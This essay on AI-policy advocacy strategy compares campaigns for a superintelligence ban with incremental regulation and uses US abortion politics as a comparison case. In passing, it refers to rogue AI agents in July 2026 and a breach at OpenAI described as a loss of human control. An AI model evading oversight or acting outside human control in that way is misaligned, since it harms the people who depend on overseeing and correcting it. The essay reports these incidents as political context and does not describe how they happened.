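In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI scientist, as well as the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a broad list made the idea harder to dismiss as the view of one party or a few eccentric researchers,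 but none of the signatories had to vote on a prohibition.

Within a year, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills containing a ban. Sobel introduced his on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but bills introduced in this way rarely become law without government help.

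Those 70 names are better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 on the earlier statement. They also suggest that ControlAI's staged approach worked. Politicians first signed a statement that was fairly easy to support, and a few months later a substantial number of them or their colleagues signed one that was much harder to support. Many may also have signed because of the rogue AI agents of July 2026, and at least one signatory, the veteran left-winger John McDonnell, had long supported causes that his party's leaders opposed.

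In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He had been moving towards this position since at least March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data-centre construction, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

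The new bill from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to do business.

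Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking personally (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Progressives want the Democratic Party's presidential candidates to take up the issue (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But the bill had almost no chance in the current Republican Congress and will expire with it in early January. Its sponsors can reintroduce it when Democrats take control, though President Trump attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI the same week they published it.

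### Opposition from people worried about AI

ITIF (2026), a technology think-tank, predictably called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. Criticism from people who want AI regulated is more informative about the limits of the hard-line approach.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, opposed the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since 2023. But he objects to a permanent ban by one country, which he thinks would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI abilities and neglect harms that AI is already causing.

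Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre of FLI. It would let developers build more capable systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. If no developer could show this, the rule would work much like a ban. But companies would have a reason to invest in safety, and they would not need a new act of Congress to proceed. Sanders and Casar can reply that their bill would also direct the government to seek a worldwide agreement. This only partly answers the objection, because the American ban would start first and other countries might never agree.

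The Alliance for Secure AI had opposed the June preemption deal, but it also declined to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right".

The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the idea of a ban, points out that the bill's sponsors say current models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Casar has correctly said that it would not pause all AI, but it might remove the best systems from the market, which is much more than most people probably imagine when they hear about a ban on superintelligence.

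By November Casar was considering a narrower bill. A day after the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, he posted a call to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In an interview he said a "skinny bill" on this could be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so he would need new wording. The idea could plausibly advance, since the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, would also let regulators limit automated AI research.

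Incremental advocates often do this, although the narrower ban would still be stricter than any AI law in force. Casar has not abandoned the larger bill. At the end of November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow AI development, Casar again called for a ban on AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

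### Polls on a pause or a ban

Campaigners often argue that the public is already on their side, and polls mostly support this, though the results depend a lot on the wording. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and roughly 60% were in favour. That spring Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded the question differently and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

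The phrase "some kinds" lets each respondent imagine the kinds they like least. Six months is also short, and the YouGov question didn't mention lost jobs, delayed medicines or what would happen if China carried on. Support might well be lower in a real campaign, where opponents would raise all of these.

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that FLI released with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines two positions. Someone who wants strict licensing can choose the first, while only the second matches the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar proposed a year later. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want companies to develop AI quickly and without rules. It is much weaker evidence of support for prison sentences or for withdrawing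 models that people already use.

### What the campaigns obtained

Most of these campaigns got furthest with something milder than their boldest request.

| Campaign | Boldest request | What got furthest | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Pause of at least six months | Discussion in Congress | Attention |
| Yudkowsky's article, 2023 | Worldwide halt, enforced by force if necessary | A question at a White House briefing | Attention |
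| Extinction statement, 2023 | No specific policy | Public responses from heads of government and the EU | Attention |
| Center for AI Policy | Licensing | Edits to three draft bills | Changes to a text |
| PauseAI | International pause | MPs' letter about Google's existing promise | Attention |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Emergency shutdown amendment and support for Sobel's bill | Changes to a text, none adopted |
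| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Ban until safe and publicly supported | Wide range of signatories | Attention |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban and temporary pause | Bill in Congress | Changes to a text |

None of these is a tangible win, but the campaigns may have helped other people win something through a radical flank effect. Supporters of the proposed ban can point out that three strict federal bills appeared within about three months of the proposal, and that each looks moderate by comparison.

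The idea that Sanders's proposed ban made other proposals look reasonable doesn't fit the order of events well, because those proposals were already under way when he announced it. White House officials had considered licensing in the spring of 2026. In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed letting officials suspend the development of a model, and by the end of the month members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed some government mechanism for slowing the industry before Sanders announced his bill, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Common Dreams. On the day of the announcement, two other representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would create voluntary standards for AI agents.

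The British dates are similar. On 14 September, six days after Sobel introduced his bill, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Committees take months to prepare such reports, so the bill can't have prompted the recommendation. Sobel also chairs the committee, which makes it harder for the government to treat the two requests as coming from separate radical and moderate wings. MP thought this separation was necessary for the effect.

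A flank effect is more plausible for the November and December bills, which came after the ban bill and were stricter than most earlier ones. But the midterms and the summer's security incidents explain those bills at least as well. Moderates also made no immediate gains when the ban bill was most prominent. The bipartisan Senate talks stalled within about a week of its publication, apparently over other disagreements.

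Supporters could argue that the campaigns worked more slowly, and that three years of letters, protests and briefings had made politicians ready to act when the incidents came. The dates of one bill can't rule this out. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the July breach at OpenAI, but describes it as a loss of human control, the danger that campaigners had been warning about since 2023. Without those warnings, politicians might have treated it as an ordinary hacking case.

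There is also little sign so far that the ban has discouraged politicians from supporting other AI legislation. The Republican Celeste Maloy put her name to the SAFE AI Act two months after Sanders and Casar published the ban.

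## Why the choice of comparison cases changes the answer

AI policy offers too little evidence to settle the argument about strategy. Since 2023 advocates have probably obtained about five concrete wins: the short-lived American reporting duty, the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. People who accepted compromises obtained all five, which seems to support incremental advocacy, but the three state laws are closer to one success than to three because New York and Illinois legislators took much of their text from California. Hard-line campaigners have also had little time, since the British and American bills to ban superintelligence date only from September 2026.

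Ongoing campaigns are especially hard to judge. Meyer (2021) warns in *Movement Analysis on the Fly* that social scientists who study only a few variables over a fixed period routinely miss many of the causes and effects of protest. For instance, a study of the 2023 pause letter that covered events only up to 2024 would have missed any influence on the politicians who wrote bills in 2026.

People in this debate borrow evidence from other fields. Levin cited the farm lobby, and Akash cited hard-line organisations that seem to draw power from their purity. Supporters of bold demands can add the abolition of slavery, while opponents can point to the many forgotten parties that made sweeping demands and won none of them. All of these precedents are real, but none is a compelling reason for the other side to change its mind.

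### The reference-class problem

A common way to estimate the chance of an event is to look at how often similar events have happened. The past cases one treats as similar form the reference class. Every event belongs to many classes, and the estimate can change depending on which one is used. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem, for which *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

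Senator Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, fits four comparison groups that suggest different odds of passing. Only a few in a hundred bills in Congress become law. This one comes from a senator whose party is about to take control of Congress, which improves its chances. It would impose licensing on a rich industry, which probably lowers them, and it follows a series of alarming accidents, which probably raises them. Someone could try to combine the groups by counting only licensing bills that came from the incoming majority after an accident, but there would be almost none to count.

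According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing comparison cases for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single prediction. An insurer can check thousands of predictions against what happened, whereas AI advocates have one campaign to plan.

Levin expected the 2024 exchange to turn into "reference class tennis", a phrase Yudkowsky used in his 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He had already complained in an email to the economist Robin Hanson (2005, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*) that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. The 2010 essay was about whether self-improving AI would transform the world. One participant in that debate had put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true.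 Hanson compared self-improving AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky would have compared it to the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

Yudkowsky accepted reference classes whose cases closely resembled each other and the case being predicted. For example, students who planned to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished about one day before it, as they had done previously, so their own past was an excellent guide. When cases are as different as farming and AI, Yudkowsky preferred to give up the analogy and reason about causes. Hanson replied that causal reasoning also relies on general concepts, such as "intelligence", and that people should ask how well those concepts have worked before. In lobbying, too, it helps to ask how a demand would change a senator's vote,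 but the answer will still depend on beliefs about senators that come from earlier cases.

### How lists of precedents mislead

Selection bias can make a list of cases misleading even when the people compiling it are trying to be fair, because the cases that come to mind are not a random sample. A related error, attribution bias, is crediting a group or strategy with results that something else caused.

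People mostly remember successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, used an example from economics to show how badly this can mislead researchers. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown fast while their governments controlled or repressed labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression seemed to explain 56% of the differences in growth. In the wider sample it explained 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Many slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as harshly, but scholars trying to explain rapid growth had not studied them.

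Studies of protest have the same weakness. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam describes a project that began with 20 American communities facing risky energy developments, whether or not anyone had protested. Only one produced a movement, and almost a third came to welcome the development. Carpenter (2011) similarly notes in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle* that several campaigns against weapons have led to bans since the early 1990s, but campaigners ignored at least as many comparable weapons.

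This bias can favour either strategy. Hard-line victories make better stories, so people remember the abolitionists and forget most groups that made equally bold demands. Quiet failures are even easier to forget, because few people noticed the attempt. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided this bias in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by asking Washington lobbyists about the most recent issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues included famous ones and obscure ones, such as payments to social workers for treating patients in nursing facilities. Four years later, policy had not changed at all on 58 of them.

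Advocates also choose what to ask for partly based on their chances of success. A group may ask for a ban because an accident has just frightened the public and a friendly president has taken office. If it wins, the accident and the president may be the main reasons. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that existing policy had a 24% chance of significant or modest change within two years when the administration was not defending it, and a 6% chance when it was. A group that made its boldest requests only in the first situation could therefore look about four times as successful as one that made them only in the second, even if boldness had no effect.

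The same mistake can make quiet lobbying look more effective than it is. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (2015) found that business did much better than other advocates in the rare cases where nobody opposed it, but worse than citizen groups when it met opposition. A lobby with few opponents can therefore have an excellent record that owes little to its discretion. Hard-liners can also look less effective than they are when even milder proposals have little chance. The ban bill from Sanders and Casar failed to advance in a Congress that did not pass the much milder FRONTIER Act either, so its failure is poor evidence that a smaller request would have done better.

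Scoring the two wings of a movement separately is also misleading when each affects the other. Suppose a radical group in one city demands an immediate end to diesel buses and blocks the depot, and the council then agrees to a moderate group's plan to replace the buses over ten years. A simple count gives the moderates a win and the radicals a loss. In a second city with no radicals, the council ignores the same moderate plan. The radicals may have caused the moderates' win in the first city, or the second council may just have had less money. The count cannot separate these explanations. It also wouldn't show the radicals' effect if the blockade had made the first council reject the plan.

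Another common mistake is to compare groups defending existing law with groups that need a new one. Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of success was whether a group wanted to keep the current policy. Defenders can safely refuse every compromise, because they get what they want if the talks collapse. A gun-rights group that wants Congress to do nothing can therefore succeed with a strategy that would fail for a group seeking a licensing law. AI safety groups were defending state laws when they fought preemption in 2025 and 2026, so their success in that fight is weak evidence about whether they should refuse compromises when they want Congress to act.

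Finally, people often relabel a group as moderate once it has won. Votes for women seemed extreme to most politicians in the mid-nineteenth century and ordinary a century later, so it is easy to forget that the early campaigners' demand was radical. The same could happen with AI licensing, which was a hard-line demand in 2023. If Congress passes the MONITOR Act in 2027, many people will probably call it the sensible alternative to a ban and count it as a win for moderation. Classifying a demand by how it looked when the group made it avoids this problem.

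### Eight invented campaigns

The definition of success can reverse the result even when everyone agrees on the facts. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, points out that success is hard to define because a movement's goals are often vague and its members may disagree about them. The table below avoids that vagueness, but the result still depends on the definition. It describes eight invented groups, each in a different state, that are worried about a chemical in food packaging.

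| Group | Final goal | Request | Accepts less? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Total ban | Warning label | Yes | Label law |
| B | Total ban | Ban in baby bottles | Yes | Ban in baby bottles |
| C | Total ban | Total ban | No | Total ban |
| D | Total ban | Total ban | No | Nothing |
| E | Total ban | Total ban | No | Nothing |
| F | Safer use | Limit on the amount | Yes | Weaker limit |
| G | Safer use | Money for testing | Yes | Nothing |
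| H | Safer use | Strict limit on the amount | No | Nothing |

Defining hard-line groups by their final goal puts A to E in that category. Three of those five groups (60%) got a law, compared with one of the three moderate groups (33%).

Someone who classifies the groups by their requests and compromises will count C, D, E and H as hard-line. Only one of those four (25%) got a law, compared with three of the four incremental groups (75%). Groups A and B now count as incremental because they pursued a radical goal in small steps, while H counts as hard-line because it would not bargain, even though it wanted something modest.

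Changing what counts as a win can reverse the result again. If only a total ban counts, the hard-liners under this second definition have one win in four and the incrementalists have none.

Defining strategies by requests and compromises is more useful for advice, because an advocate can change a request more easily than a belief about what the world needs. But judging whether a warning label was worth having requires an estimate of how much each law reduces the danger, which this definition does not provide.

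### A 2% chance against a series of steps

Levin's remark about taking a 2% chance at the full policy allows a rough calculation. Suppose the full policy is worth 100 points and only the law in force when dangerous AI systems arrive matters. A hard-line campaign that makes one attempt, with a 2% chance of success, has an expected value of 2 points.

An incremental campaign tries to pass one step in each two-year Congress, with a 50% chance each time. If it fails, it retries the same step in the next Congress. One step, perhaps a reporting duty, is worth 1 point. Two steps are worth 5, three 15, four 30 and five 50. The values rise quickly because a reporting duty does little until an agency has the staff and powers to act on the reports.

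In ten years, the campaign can make five attempts, which have 32 equally likely combinations of outcomes. One combination produces no steps, five produce one step, ten produce two, ten produce three, five produce four, and one produces all five. The expected value is therefore (5 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 15 + 5 × 30 + 1 × 50) ÷ 32, or about 12.7 points, which is more than six times the value of the single hard-line attempt.

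With only two years, the incremental campaign has a 50% chance of getting 1 point, so its expected value is 0.5, a quarter of the hard-line attempt's.

Hard-liners can also try more than once, so the table includes a campaign that has a new 2% chance in every Congress.

| Years available | One hard-line attempt | Hard-line attempt every two years | Incremental steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
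| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 12.7 |

When incremental advocacy is compared with a single hard-line attempt, the ranking of the two strategies reverses between four and six years. When it is compared with repeated hard-line attempts, the two are level at eight years, and the incremental strategy is ahead only after that.

These flips depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the real chance of passing the full policy is 0.2% instead of 2%, incremental steps are better in every row. If each step has a 35% chance instead of 50%, ten years of incremental work is worth about 6.4 points, less than repeated hard-line attempts. The calculation also assumes that nobody repeals a step, though President Trump ended the 2023 reporting duty within fifteen months. Someone who thinks only the full policy would prevent a catastrophe would value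 every partial step at zero, and so would favour the hard line at any deadline.

Nobody can measure the 2% or the 50% directly, so people estimate them from past campaigns and still have to choose the right ones.

### What a comparison should share with AI policy

A past campaign is more informative about AI if it has most of these features:

- Advocates need a new law, and their opponents win if nothing happens.
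- A few rich companies would bear most of the cost, while the benefits would be spread thinly across the public.
- The worst harm lies in the future, and experts disagree about how likely it is.
- The technology can change a great deal in the time it takes to pass a law.
- Support and opposition cross party lines, or did when the campaign began.
- States, the national government and foreign governments can all act, and each worries about what the others will do.
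- A sudden event can change what politicians are willing to consider, as Anthropic's Mythos announcement did.

No other field has all seven features. Climate campaigners face rich opponents and warn about future harm, but they have been campaigning for decades. Landmine campaigners wanted governments to give up a technology, but it was old and cheap and had many visible victims. Abortion opponents have worked in both state capitals and Washington, but not to regulate a fast-moving industry. The gun lobby has mostly defended existing rights against new restrictions.

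A difference between a comparison case and AI safety is less of a problem when it is clear which strategy the difference favours. Climate campaigners had more time for small measures to build on each other than AI advocates may have, so the success of incremental advocacy on climate would only modestly support using it in AI. Its failure would be more worrying, because it would have failed under easier conditions.

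### Comparing strategies within one field

The best available remedy is to compare groups within a field where people tried both strategies and the results can be dated. Such groups faced similar opponents, voters and courts, unlike farmers and abolitionists.

Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, provide some support for this. They simulated researchers who could study only two cases out of as many as 100, and compared 11 rules for choosing them. The true effect was always 1. The researchers did best when they chose two cases that differed greatly in the factor of interest and were otherwise alike. With 100 cases to choose from, the typical error under this rule was 0.36, compared with 12.8 for choosing two cases with very different outcomes and 17.3 for choosing at random. Random selection therefore works badly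 for two cases, although it works well for 98 lobbying issues. Adding a preference for different outcomes to a good rule raised the error to about 1.6.

It is therefore better to choose two groups that used different strategies under similar conditions, and then find out what happened to each, than to balance a famous victory with a famous defeat. This is harder in politics than in the simulations, where the researchers could measure the other influence on the outcome exactly. Nobody can measure how favourable a political moment is with that precision.

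Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly choose cases for practical reasons and work out the comparison afterwards. The choice of abortion, guns, farm subsidies, climate and landmines is open to the same criticism, since all are prominent and well documented. These cases can show how a strategy worked or failed, but not how often it works.

It is therefore important to trace the steps between a campaign and a result, including what each group was demanding at the time, how the text changed, who requested the change, and what officials did next. Dates can rule out some explanations. For example, the proposed ban on superintelligence could not have prompted the FRONTIER Act, which came earlier. Documents can also provide evidence for a connection. Newsom's announcement of the working group on the day he vetoed SB 1047 links that failed bill to SB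 53.

Tracing is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the campaign. It can help to compare the state with a neighbour that had similar politics but no such campaign, or to study a group that changed its strategy while its opponents stayed the same. American abortion politics has both kinds of variation, with fifty state legislatures and a movement that argued about strategy for half a century.

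## Abortion opponents in the United States: gradual restrictions and personhood laws

American abortion opponents have disagreed much more about strategy than about goals. In *Reversing the Reversal of Roe*, the legal historian Mary Ziegler (2024) writes that their central goal since the 1960s has been fetal personhood, the legal recognition of a fetus as a person with a right to life. In Roe v. Wade (1973), the Supreme Court rejected that idea and found a constitutional right to abortion. States could no longer ban abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb.

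Hard-liners demanded personhood laws or outright bans, while incrementalists passed smaller restrictions that judges might accept. The Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022 in a case about one of these smaller restrictions, but that does not settle which wing deserves the credit.

### The amendment that failed

The movement first tried to amend the Constitution, which normally requires the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1981 the National Right to Life Committee, one of the largest groups, approved a text that treated every human being as a person from fertilisation and allowed an exception only to prevent a death.

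The amendment that reached a Senate vote was much milder. Senator Orrin Hatch's 1981 version, quoted in Human Life Action's *Human Life Amendment Highlights*, stated that the Constitution secured no right to abortion and gave Congress and the states power to pass laws on the subject. It would not itself have banned abortion. Time's *Congress shies from abortion and other hot social issues* contrasted it with the "more radical approach" of Senator Jesse Helms, who wanted Congress to declare by statute that life begins at conception.

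Hatch reintroduced his amendment in January 1983 with Thomas Eagleton, a liberal Democrat, and it went to the full Senate after a 9–9 committee vote, according to CAFE's *They Want a Total Ban*. On 28 June, 49 senators voted for it and 50 against, 17 short of two-thirds. Because the amendment was a compromise, its defeat is weak evidence against hard-line requests in particular. It suggests that no version could have passed, since this one failed even though Republicans controlled the Senate and President Reagan was sympathetic.

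### Model laws and test cases

Americans United for Life (AUL), a group founded in 1971, had already begun preparing an alternative to a constitutional amendment. Its lawyers worried that Congress might never pass an amendment, and that even a successful one would need defending in court. AUL wrote model laws restricting abortion, lobbied state legislators to pass them and then defended them before federal judges. Each case gave the Supreme Court a chance to narrow Roe without admitting that the decision had been wrong.

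The Hyde Amendment, which Congress first passed in 1976 as part of a spending bill, showed how this could work. It stopped Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, from paying for most abortions. Its defenders argued in court, without attacking Roe, that a right to decide on an abortion was not a right to have the government pay for one, and in 1980 the Supreme Court agreed by 5 to 4. Ziegler cites estimates that the amendment stopped more than 200,000 patients who might have had an abortion from having one. Congress has kept renewing it, so it reached every stage on the scale of influence, including changed conduct and survival over time.

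In the 1980s AUL turned to Roe's viability line. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, Reagan's first appointee, had criticised the line in a 1983 dissent, and AUL's lawyers saw an opportunity. Few abortions took place that late in pregnancy, so moving the line would look like a modest change. But if judges came to see the line as arbitrary, they might start to doubt the rest of Roe's framework.

The strategy seemed to have failed in 1992, when the Court reaffirmed the right to abortion by 5 to 4 in Planned Parenthood v. Casey, even though Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. But the ruling also made restrictions easier to defend by allowing them before viability if they did not place an "undue burden" on the decision to have an abortion. Waiting periods and similar rules spread, and Ziegler notes that abortion became hard to obtain across large parts of the country well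 before 2022.

Opponents' next major campaign was against a single late-term procedure, which they called partial-birth abortion. The Court struck down Nebraska's ban by 5 to 4 in 2000. Congress passed a federal ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it by 5 to 4 in 2007, after Samuel Alito had replaced O'Connor.

The 2007 ruling left other methods legal, so it may have prevented few abortions, but its legal effects were larger. Chief Justice John Roberts (2022), in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, explained that until 2007 the Court had recognised only two reasons for a state to regulate abortion, the woman's health and the protection of potential life. The 2007 ruling added others that had nothing to do with viability, such as preserving the integrity of the medical profession. Roberts gave this as one reason for abandoning the viability line, which is unusually direct evidence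 that one small win helped with a later one.

### Personhood measures and heartbeat laws

Hard-liners saw the 2007 ruling as a disgrace. American Right to Life's *Legacy of Judas* called it a "virtual PBA [partial-birth abortion] manual" because the justices had described other ways to carry out late abortions. Activists in several states began campaigning to write personhood into state constitutions. Robert Muise, a lawyer who supported them, wanted a "train wreck with Roe v. Wade", according to Women's eNews' *November Ballots Split Anti-Abortion Strategists* (2008).

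The fullest reply came from inside the movement, in an 11-page memo opposing the personhood campaigns by James Bopp, the general counsel of the National Right to Life Committee, and a colleague. In *Pro-life Strategy Issues*, Bopp and Coleson (2007) counted two justices who would vote to overturn Roe and two more who might, one short of a majority even if all four did. They predicted that the lower courts would strike down any state ban, the Supreme Court would refuse to hear the case, and the state would have to pay the other side's lawyers. They also warned that if the Court did take the case, it might base the right to abortion on sex equality, which would endanger existing restrictions.

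Bopp and Coleson also thought the choice of subject affected public opinion, because the campaign against the late-term procedure made abortion-rights supporters defend something many people found disturbing, whereas personhood forced abortion opponents to talk about rape and incest. The memo cited polls showing a favourable shift, but Legal History Blog (2012) described an argument by the law professor Caitlin Borgmann that the gradual strategy had failed to persuade people.

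The Thomas More Law Center, where Muise worked, responded to the advice to be patient by quoting Martin Luther King: "'Wait' has always meant 'Never.'" The worry was reasonable in 2007, when the movement had already waited 34 years.

Voters have repeatedly rejected personhood measures. Coloradans did so in 2008, 2010 and 2014. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an amendment that would have made every fertilised or cloned human embryo a person under the state constitution, as Christianity Today's *Mississippi Personhood Initiative Defeated* reported. About 58% voted against it, in one of the country's most conservative states. In 2018 Mississippi's legislators passed a 15-week limit on abortion by large majorities. The contrast suggests that how much advocates asked for mattered even where abortion had few defenders, although legislators and voters may judge such measures differently.

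Heartbeat bills were a second hard-line approach. They banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks, when many women have only just learned they are pregnant. Ohio legislators introduced an early one in 2011, but Ohio Right to Life declined to support it because the group expected the law to lose in court. North Dakota enacted a heartbeat law in 2013. Much as the memo had predicted, a district court struck the law down, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2016.

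### Texas's SB 8

Texas got around this problem in 2021 with SB 8. The law also banned abortion at about six weeks, but it barred state officials from enforcing the ban. Instead, almost any private person could sue someone who performed or assisted an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000. Clinics normally challenge a law by asking a judge to stop officials from enforcing it, but under SB 8 there was hardly any official for a judge to stop.

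SB 8 took effect on 1 September 2021, and late that night the Supreme Court declined by 5 to 4 to block it. Researchers at the University of Texas found that legal abortions in Texas, the second most populous state, fell by about half in the first month, though some women travelled elsewhere. Hard-liners had therefore achieved this reduction almost ten months before the Court overturned Roe.

The Texas law was a tangible win for a hard-line request and the strongest counterexample to the memo. But the request was no bolder than North Dakota's, and Texas succeeded because of an ingenious enforcement method and a different Supreme Court. Roberts and the three liberal justices voted to block the law, and they would probably have had a majority a year earlier, when Ruth Bader Ginsburg was still alive.

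### Mississippi's request in Dobbs

Mississippi's 15-week law was a gradual measure in the AUL tradition. Lower courts struck it down because it banned abortion several weeks before viability, and in June 2020 the state asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The state deliberately kept its request narrow, writing in its petition that its questions did "not require the Court to overturn" Roe or Casey. Only a one-sentence footnote hinted at a broader request.

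Ginsburg died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her in October. In May 2021 the Court agreed to decide one question in the case, whether all bans before viability are unconstitutional. Mississippi filed its main brief in July, calling Roe and Casey "egregiously wrong" and asking the Court to overrule both. The timing strongly suggests that the state asked for more because it now had a better chance of getting it.

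In *Brief of Scholars of Court Procedure as Amici Curiae* (Mathieson and Yorke, 2021), a group of law professors objected that the state had first argued that Casey's undue-burden test should apply to all abortion regulations and then called the same test unworkable. They asked the Court to dismiss the case, since it generally refuses to decide questions that a petition has not raised. The professors supported the clinic, but Roberts, who voted for Mississippi, described the state's change of position in much the same way, calling it a "gambit" that the majority had rewarded.

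On 24 June 2022 six justices upheld the 15-week law, and five of them overturned Roe. Roberts, the sixth, would have dropped the viability line without deciding whether the Constitution protects any right to abortion. He thought women needed a reasonable opportunity to choose and that 15 weeks was enough.

His opinion shows how much smaller the original request had been. The vast majority of abortions take place in the first trimester, so a ruling like his would have let states ban relatively few. Total bans would probably have stayed unconstitutional for the time being, and the legality of heartbeat laws would have been in doubt. Mississippi would have won, but the movement would have needed to win at least one more case.

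Roberts also shows that Mississippi never refused the smaller win. He pointed out that the state's brief argued at length that it should win even if the Court rejected only the viability rule, although the majority wrote that the parties had presented "no half-measures". Asking for a lot is fairly safe in court because a lawyer can request everything and list a fallback in the same document, whereas a lobbyist who names a fallback will often be offered only that.

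Even in its larger request, Mississippi asked the Court only to let states ban abortion, which is close to what Hatch's amendment would have achieved in 1983. It did not ask for personhood, which would have required states to ban abortion.

| Measure | What it sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyde Amendment, 1976 | No Medicaid money for most abortions | Upheld in 1980 and still in force |
| Hatch-Eagleton amendment, 1983 | No constitutional right to abortion | Failed in the Senate |
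| Federal procedure ban, 2003 | End of one late-term method | Upheld in 2007 |
| Mississippi personhood amendment, 2011 | Legal rights from fertilisation | Rejected by voters |
| North Dakota heartbeat law, 2013 | Ban at about six weeks | Struck down |
| Mississippi's 15-week law, 2018 | Ban several weeks before viability | Struck down, then upheld in 2022 |
| Texas's SB 8, 2021 | Ban at about six weeks | Took effect while Roe still stood |

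### The change in the Court

The makeup of the Supreme Court may have mattered more than either kind of law. Ziegler concludes that abortion opponents "needed a new Court, not new arguments". The history of abortion law that the majority relied on in 2022 had been in print since 2006, and lawyers had been making some of the other arguments since the 1980s. The main change since Casey was in the justices, and President Trump had appointed three of the five who overturned Roe.

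South Carolina provides a test of this explanation. In January 2023 its supreme court struck down a six-week ban under the state constitution. The legislature passed a nearly identical law, the court's membership changed, and the court upheld the new law within the year.

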